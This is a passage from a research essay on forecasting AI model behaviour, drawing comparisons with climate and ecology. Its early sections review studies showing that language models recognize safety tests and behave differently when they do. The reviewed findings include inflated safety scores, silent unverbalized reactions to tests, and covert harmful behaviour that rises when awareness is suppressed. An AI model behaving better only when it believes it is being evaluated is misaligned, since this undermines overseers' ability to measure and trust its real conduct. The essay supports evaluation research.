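The Olmo models help show where this tendency comes from, because their developers publish versions from each stage of training. A base model first learns to predict text. It then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally practises reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Heidari and colleagues measured the share of answers with any sign of awareness after each stage.

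| Stage | Olmo with 7 billion weights | Olmo with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Two other studies also found an increase in the last stage for the larger model. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two releases that differ only in about three additional weeks of reinforcement learning. Remarks about tests were roughly twice as common in the later release. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of harmful requests and found similar rates of such remarks after the two middle stages and a much higher rate after the last.

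One plausible explanation is that problems with a checkable answer resemble tests, so this stage gives a model a lot of practice in a test-like setting. None of these comparisons checks that explanation. The internal direction that Heidari and colleagues used for their probe hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, so the increase may reflect a greater tendency to mention tests rather than a better ability to recognize them. Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that developers train the leading models quite differently, so the pattern may not hold for them.

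### Does recognition change behaviour?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it matters when a model remarks that it is being tested. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom found that models refuse more harmful requests when they mention a test, a result Bharadwaj and Kirk summarize as inflated safety scores. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found a much smaller effect in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding such remarks to open models' reasoning or removing them changed the answers slightly at most.

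Both results could be right if the remarks and the refusals have a common cause. They would then tend to occur together, but suppressing the remarks would not prevent the refusals. Feng and colleagues looked for such a cause inside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They identified 5,000 internal units whose activity changes when the model mentions a test, then held those units at their usual level for other text. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

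The missing remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals, which also occurred in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. The same units also contribute directly to refusal, and losing that contribution caused about half of the drop. When the researchers preserved it while still suppressing the remarks, roughly half of the lost refusals returned.

If an experimenter turns "awareness" up or down inside a network and refusals change, the experimenter may have altered refusal directly rather than through awareness. A plant researcher would have a similar problem if heating a growth chamber also dried out the soil.

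The remarks may still matter in other settings. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was removed and less common when it was added. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Knecht and colleagues, because covert harmful behaviour is different from refusing a request.

Models don't always behave more safely when they recognize a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that they sometimes try harder to pass and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions.

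| Introduction to the request | Average share of requests with which the models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the answer | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader made the models more cautious, but so did telling them that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. There was a lot of variation behind the averages, and only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant. Across models, only one of the 15 correlations between measures of recognition, behaviour and control was significant.

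The kind of test a model thinks it faces can also affect its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Testers who wanted to correct for awareness would therefore need a separate correction for each kind of suspicion.

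A model can also keep reacting to tests after its remarks about them are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had already been trained to use a certain harmless coding style more often in tests. After the researchers removed every remark about tests that they could detect, the models still used the style more often in tests than in real use, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because these models were trained to react to tests, the result shows that a silent reaction is possible, but not how common it is.

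In other work, the models' reaction to being tested seems to have made little difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training on bad advice changed two small models. His questions looked like test questions, so he checked whether the most obvious ones gave different results. The models changed no less on those than on the others, though he could not rule out an effect.

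### What test results leave open

A little arithmetic shows how much recognition can matter in the worst case. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of the prompts in a safety test, for instance by helping with a dangerous request. It recognizes a share q of the prompts as a test, and it never mistakes real use for a test. Then

test failure rate = q × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

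Only the second rate applies in real use, and testers can't calculate it from the test result, even if they know q. At one extreme, the model never fails when it recognizes a test, so all the failures come from the other prompts, and the rate in real use is 5/(1 − q) percent. At the other extreme, as many of the failures as possible come from the recognized prompts.

| Share of test prompts recognized | Lowest possible failure rate in real use | Highest possible failure rate in real use |
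|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 45.5% | 0% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 95% or more | 0% | 100% |

The second and third rows use the two measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 5 percent failure rate is invented. If the model recognized only the tests it mentioned, the failure rate in real use would be almost the same as in the test. If it recognized all the tests it identified when asked, the rate in real use could be nearly twice as high as in the test, or much lower. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 5 percent more precisely but would not narrow these ranges.

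If the testers knew which prompts the model had recognized as tests, they could estimate the failure rate from the others, as the ecologist used first captures. Suppose the model recognizes 800 of 1,000 prompts and fails on 50 of the 1,000. If 10 of those failures are among the 200 unrecognized prompts, the failure rate in real use should be about 5 percent. If all 50 are, it should be about 25 percent. This works only if the 200 prompts otherwise resemble real use, and they might not, since a model may be least likely to recognize a test when the request is mild.

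The calculation left out that models sometimes suspect they are being tested even in real use. Donnelly and colleagues found that 9.5 percent of an open model's answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, remarked on someone's intention to test the model. Some of those users may have been testing a chatbot for fun. The more often models suspect this in real use, the closer their behaviour there will be to their behaviour in tests.

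For a correlative forecast, the main danger is that recognition changes over time. Three successive models might each fail on 5 percent of the prompts they don't recognize and on none of those they do. If they recognize 0, 50 and 80 percent of the test prompts, their measured failure rates are 5, 2.5 and 1 percent. A curve fitted to these rates would predict that the next model will hardly ever fail, although real users would have seen no improvement. Safety training and recognition could both lower the measured rate, and the test scores alone can't separate their effects. The learned climate models had the same difficulty separating the effects of CO2 and sea temperature.

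Scaling laws for loss are much less vulnerable to this problem, because developers usually measure loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training text, which gives a network little to recognize as a test. The problem arises when forecasters predict behaviour, such as refusing, lying or following instructions under pressure.

### Do internal measurements escape the problem?

A probe is like a thermometer in that recording a network's activations doesn't change them. But someone has to supply the input that produces those activations. If the network computes something different when it detects a test, even a perfect probe used during a test won't show what the network computes in ordinary use.

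A mechanism-based forecast could include the reaction, just as the trapping models include two capture rates. Researchers would look for an internal variable that represents "this is a test" and work out how it affects the network's answers. They could then predict behavior in real use by setting the variable to "not a test". To check whether they had found the right variable, they would need to know when the network had recognized a test.

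Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide such a check. They trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognizes a test, while rarely mentioning tests in its reasoning. They labeled each prompt by whether the symbol appeared, and used three kinds of internal measurement to predict that label from the model's activations: simple probes; the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce; and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each, measured just before the model began its reasoning.

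| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| First set designed to study test recognition | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Second set designed to study test recognition | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method worked reliably on all four sets. The scores for the puzzles are also less impressive than they look, because the prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relied on obvious cues.

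The symbol is an imperfect label, so the methods may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. It appeared in almost all answers to one set of exam questions but in only 5 percent of answers to a set of harmful requests. The original model had mentioned an intention to test it in 14 percent of its answers to the same requests. The symbol seems to appear when a question looks like an exam, but not when the model suspects the purpose of a request, which matters more for safety tests.

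Internal measurement did better in Kaplan's experiment. He trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The model's answers didn't get noticeably worse until the harmful share reached 90 percent, but readings of its activations shifted steadily as the share increased. When he switched off the reasoning, the answers also shifted steadily, closely matching the readings. The readings had detected a change that an ordinary test of the model would have missed.

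Kaplan could confirm his readings because he had a second way to reveal the change. Researchers have no equally clear way to check whether a network has recognized a particular test. They can ask the model, but the question changes the input. They can look for remarks about being tested, but the model may not make any. They can also label prompts by where they came from, but a model can fail to recognize a real test or mistake an ordinary conversation for one.

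The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that even if researchers found a variable that tracked a model's recognition of a test, setting it to "not a test" could give the wrong forecast. In QwQ-32B, this would also remove part of the model's tendency to refuse, so the forecast would overstate how often the model complies with harmful requests in real use. A useful account of the mechanism would have to separate recognition from refusal, which Feng and colleagues did only partly.

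The nearest equivalent of an unmarked mouse may be a conversation that began as real use. Testers can take such a conversation, remove the last replies and have the new model write them instead. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the model in the original conversation still explained around a tenth of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Replayed conversations also come from past use, so they can't show how a model will behave in a kind of use that nobody has tried yet.

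## How forecasts are checked: past climates, earlier models and repeated training

Climate scientists cannot check a forecast for 2080 until that year, but they can compare old forecasts with what has since happened and test their models on climates of the distant past, much as ecologists did with fossil pollen. Researchers who study neural networks can also create unfamiliar conditions themselves, at least for small networks.

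### Old projections of global temperature

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Nobody could have tuned these models to that warming, whereas a model used for a hindcast may have been tuned to the outcome. Ten projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

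A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to CO2 or because people emitted more or less than the modelers assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. On that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

Correcting for errors in the assumed forcing can substantially change a climate model's measured error. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 model overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. For a given forcing, the model warmed roughly 21 percent too much (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

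The table gives skill scores, where 1 is a perfect projection and anything below 0 is worse than projecting no change.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

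Mitchell's projection was accurate partly because two errors cancelled. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, which made the projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made the forcing too small. The low score for Hansen's low-emissions scenario may be weak evidence about his model, because the correction works poorly when the assumed forcing is very different from the real one.

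"No change" is a weak baseline, and Hausfather and colleagues didn't test a serious correlative forecast. But in the 1970s the record showed little warming, and many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would hardly have predicted the warming that followed. This is good evidence for the lesson, though it covers only global average temperature, which the energy budget constrains unusually well. The 17 projections also aren't all independent, since five come from two of Hansen's papers.

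### A model that failed on past climates

The warming since 1970 is small compared with some changes in the distant past. In the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the planet was much hotter and the air contained far more CO2. UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* describes a test of CESM2, a leading American climate model, against reconstructions of that period. CESM2 warms by 5.3 °C when CO2 doubles, and the researchers concluded that this is probably too much. Its predecessor, which warms by 4.2 °C, reproduced the Eocene temperatures well.

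CESM2 also simulated the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, as much colder than the geological evidence indicates. In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues swapped different versions of the cloud formulas into the model and traced the excess cooling to new formulas for cloud particles and ice formation.

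So tests against both hotter and colder past climates exposed a fault in the part of the model that modelers have to fit. But modelers have few such climates to test on, and the reconstructions also contain errors. If modelers use the ice age to choose better cloud formulas, it is no longer an independent test of those formulas.

### Training again with one change

We have only one Earth, so no one can run controlled experiments on the climate itself, as the climate scientist Noah Diffenbaugh told the Associated Press (2019). Researchers training a network can save a copy at any step, restart from it with the same data and get the same result, apart from rounding. If they change one thing and the result differs, they know what caused the difference.

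Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how networks forget. They trained language models with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether the models preferred "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because", even though "he" is more common overall. After 925 training steps, one model was right on 94 percent of such items. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none, although it was still training on the same kind of text, and the change was not visible in its loss curve.

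Li and Sreedhar suspected that the rule disappears when the training text rarely demonstrates it. All nine models trained on TinyStories, where girls' names and "she" often occur together, kept the rule, and none of the models trained on web text did. Because the two collections differ in many other ways, they also trained new models on edited versions of TinyStories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in a chosen share of cases and leaving everything else identical. The three models trained with 44 percent of the cases changed kept the rule, while the three trained with all of them changed lost it.

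They repeated the experiment with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" before vowels | Average final accuracy of three models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Accuracy on unrelated rules changed by at most 0.05. A comparable climate experiment would replay the twentieth century six times, changing only the emissions each time.

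Li and Sreedhar also wrote down their predictions before seeing the data. The predictions about removing a rule were right wherever the test was valid, but some others failed, including one about the models' internal preference for "he". Adding evidence for "she" to the web text, at up to three times the density of such evidence in TinyStories, didn't bring the rule back. The frequency of the evidence therefore predicts which rules a model will lose better than it predicts how to restore them.

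Researchers have also retrained larger models to study behaviour closer to what developers worry about. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights with and without text about AI. Those trained without it misbehaved less often, and adding text about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour much further.

Repeating a training run with only the random seed changed shows how much results can vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) did this for five sizes of language model, with ten runs of each, and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions.

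### Models that developers train only once

These experiments are practical because the networks are small. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. By that estimate, one of Li and Sreedhar's runs took about 2 × 10^16 calculations. A run of 10^23 calculations, which is modest by the standards of leading developers, uses as many as five million runs of that size.

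A developer can't repeat its largest training run ten times to measure the effect of chance, or once for every change someone wants to test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that even extensive model-specific tuning isn't feasible at that scale. Outside researchers have even less access, because the leading American companies generally keep their best models' weights private and don't publish the training data. For these researchers, a frontier model is like the Earth in that there is only one and they can't rerun its history, though they can send it as many questions as they can afford.

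Forecasts about such models therefore have to come from smaller or earlier ones.

### The record for loss

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is final loss and C is training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code. It later reported that the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI hadn't published the forecast in advance, so readers had to rely on its own account.

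Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since registered a forecast before the outcome was known. Using runs that took a 300th of the compute, it predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2 percent. Under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, changing that model's compute by only about 10 percent would change its loss by the same amount.

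That is impressive given how widely Mlodozeniec and Frei's curves diverged over the same distance, though a carefully designed set of runs may constrain the forecast more tightly. Marin also preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-weight model of another design. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model's loss was lower than predicted, which is good for the developer but still a forecasting error.

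Small models are harder to learn from than these successes suggest. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, at each size, they could see no law. They needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned run can hide the trend. They also warn that, even with good tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

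### The record for tasks

A developer can't tell from a lower loss whether a model will answer medical questions well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend.

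They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three of these scaled differently in the two groups' experiments, even though both groups had trained on some of the same text. One question-answering task gave a clean curve in one group's results and an irregular one in the other's. A second task seemed to have no trend in one group's results, but only because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it.

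Some of the irregularity seems to come from fitting one formula to every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families it hadn't been trained on. It is a better correlative model, but it doesn't explain why one task improves and another doesn't.

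*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts within single training runs. Forecasters saw the first fifth of each of 682 real runs and predicted the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the departures from trend that a developer would most like to foresee.

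### From one generation of models to the next

These forecasts all concern models trained in broadly known ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a relationship fitted to one generation of models holds for the next. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of finished models fall below. They then checked what share of newer models scored below the estimate for their compute.

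On four of six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. On difficult mathematics, newer models crossed the line more often than expected, so the line was out of date.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. The intended share of models below the line is 98 percent, so an error of more than two points is possible only if the share is too low, and a share of 96 percent would mean that twice as many models beat the line as intended. A line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only a few months apart and stayed within the range of compute that both periods covered. They therefore tested whether the relationship lasts, but not whether it extends to larger models.

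*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from a table of other models' published scores. This works well for many models, but the predictions are unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table, a limit that ecologists would recognize.

### Can earlier models play the part of past climates?

The Eocene climate was a different state of the same planet, governed by the same laws of radiation, so a climate model's errors about the Eocene count against its forecast for 2080. An earlier language model, however, is a different system from its successor, with different training data and often a different architecture and training method. In ecological terms, it is closer to a related species than to the same forest in a warmer period.

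How well an earlier model can stand in for its successor depends on what the two have in common. Marin's small and large models shared a training recipe, and the forecast of loss was excellent. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size or architecture differs. This holds only while the training data stay the same, and developers change their data with almost every generation.

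Particular behaviours can depend on model size as well. Li and Sreedhar found that the smallest models in the public Pythia family also learned the pronoun rule and then lost it, while those with 410 million weights or more kept it. A forecast based only on the smallest models would have been wrong for the larger ones. But the loss was deepest in the smallest model, so a forecaster who had studied several sizes could have seen it shrink as the models grew.

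Changes in training method are the hardest case. Training o1 to reason was such a change, and McCoy and colleagues predicted only the direction of its effect. Researchers have thousands of models to study but only a handful of changes on that scale, so they have few of the independent trials they most need. Newer models may also recognize tests that older ones didn't.

It is therefore reasonable to test forecasts of loss under a fixed training recipe against earlier models, much as climate models are tested against past climates. Forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead can be tested the same way, with less confidence. Earlier models are weak evidence of how a model will behave after a new kind of training, though they are often the only evidence available.

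Climate scientists can also more easily work out why a forecast failed. Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in a model's physics from errors in its assumed emissions because they knew what the actual emissions were. When a forecast for a closed AI model fails, outsiders usually don't know how much compute and data were used to train it, so they can't tell whether the curve was wrong or only their estimates of compute and data.

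### A contest between trends and mechanisms

None of this evidence compares the two kinds of forecast directly. Li and colleagues, who trained the bracket networks, write that interpretability researchers rarely predict a model's outputs on unseen inputs. More often, they test an explanation by intervening on the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that researchers should use their explanations to predict failures that existing tests miss, so that the results count for or against those explanations.

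A fair contest would have one team forecast from the scores of earlier models and another from what it knows of their mechanisms. Suppose a developer is about to add a new training stage, and both teams forecast how often the new model will make up a source. Each gives a range that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, and lodges it with an outside body before anyone runs the model. A standard way to score such a range is

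score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the answer falls outside it

where lower is better. If the trend team says 2 to 6 percent, the mechanism team says 5 to 15 percent and the answer is 9 percent, the trend team scores 4 + 10 × 3 = 34 and the mechanism team scores 10. If the answer is 4 percent, the trend team scores 4 and the mechanism team scores 10 + 10 × 1 = 20.

The questions should range from familiar conditions to very unfamiliar ones because, if the lesson holds, the mechanism team's advantage will grow as conditions become less familiar. The trend team should use the best methods available, for the same reason as in ecology. The developer should disclose the training details afterwards so that both teams can correct for wrong assumptions about them, as Hausfather and colleagues did for emissions. The contest would need many new models, because one surprise in training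 could spoil all the forecasts for a model.

Nobody appears to have run such a contest on neural networks, although several studies contain parts of it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) recorded 11 forecasts in May about models not yet released, and specified a result that would refute each one. The forecasts are based on a proposed cause, that training models to be helpful makes them too eager to give advice when someone needs sympathy. But the paper used its own registry, and no rival team made forecasts from trends.

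Zhao and colleagues came close to a comparison in one experiment. They trained models with various code changes that took effect only after the first fifth of training, so the early curves gave no hint of them. Two language models read descriptions of the changes and correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this way. Picking whichever run was ahead was right for 46 percent of the pairs. Knowing the cause clearly gave better predictions than the trend here, but that knowledge was about training in general and didn't come from studying a network's internal computations.

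The closest design is in *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a language model to forecast the results of 336 machine-learning experiments, such as the effect of changing the features that a model uses to predict whether a chemical is toxic. The forecaster received a description of the experiment either alone, with an AI system's explanation of what should happen, or with an explanation written for a different case. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

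The explanations produced no confirmed gain in accuracy. In the toxicity experiments, the average error was 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with an explanation from another case. But the difference between two forecasts of the same result fell by 64.5 percent with the right explanation and 59.1 percent with the other. This closer agreement without a confirmed gain in accuracy looks like the "illusion of predictive power" that Schymanski and colleagues warned about in species models.

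In a separate check, Ning and colleagues gave the forecaster the true mechanism, written by a researcher, and its average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. So the forecaster could use a correct explanation. The other explanations came from AI systems reasoning about an experiment rather than from anyone examining a network, so the result doesn't settle how well interpretability researchers would do. It suggests that a contest should include a team with a plausible but wrong mechanism, to check that any gain comes from the mechanism being right.

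Researchers could hold a first forecasting contest without waiting for a leading developer, because Marin has published its models at many sizes, along with copies saved during training. They could study the smaller models, register forecasts of how the largest will respond to kinds of input nobody has yet given it, and then run it on those inputs. Testing forecasts about a change in training method would cost more, because someone would have to train new models.
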